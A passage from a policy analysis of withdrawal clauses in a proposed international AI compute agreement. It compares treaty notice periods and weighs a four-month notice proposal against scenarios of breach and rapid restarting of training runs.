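| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States, effective in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | none |
| START | 6 months | none |
| New START | 3 months | none |
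| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | none |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after an initial 3 | United States, twice |

(Finke gives the notice period of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but its Article X says three.)

The nuclear treaties generally require a withdrawing state to cite "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. This requirement has not prevented disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed it before the notice period ended, and withdrew again in 2003. Many governments still don't accept that it left legally. A state may also stop complying without withdrawing, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START and accused the United States of violating the treaty.

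Finke recommends that a compute agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal. He imagines that a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began could resume before the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods across 86 international agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

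A government may be more willing to join if it can legally withdraw, and less tempted to cheat in secret if its view of AI changes. Notice of withdrawal also gives the other side a warning that a secret breach would not. But Finke's four months are based on the time it takes to construct a building, and a member that already has 100,000 H100s doesn't need to build anything. It could give notice and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP 29 days after the limits stopped applying to it, or after it began to ignore them.

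A notice period is even less suitable for a government that has just discovered a breach. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping until month 18.9 without a delay before the leader can restart, until month 14.8 with a one-month delay, and until month 10.9 with a two-month delay. On these figures, four months' notice would make it worth keeping for only about the first four months. Gan's dates are illustrative, but they fit poorly with Finke's recommendation that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out when to relax the limits.

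The agreement could set different waiting periods depending on a state's reason for ending its compliance. A state that wanted to leave because of an outsider, or because it had changed its mind, would give four months' notice, and inspectors would keep full access to its chips until the notice expired. A state that could show serious evidence of a breach could suspend its own obligations within days. Negotiators would have to define serious evidence in advance, because otherwise a state that wanted to restart for its own reasons could avoid the notice period by accusing its partner of a breach.
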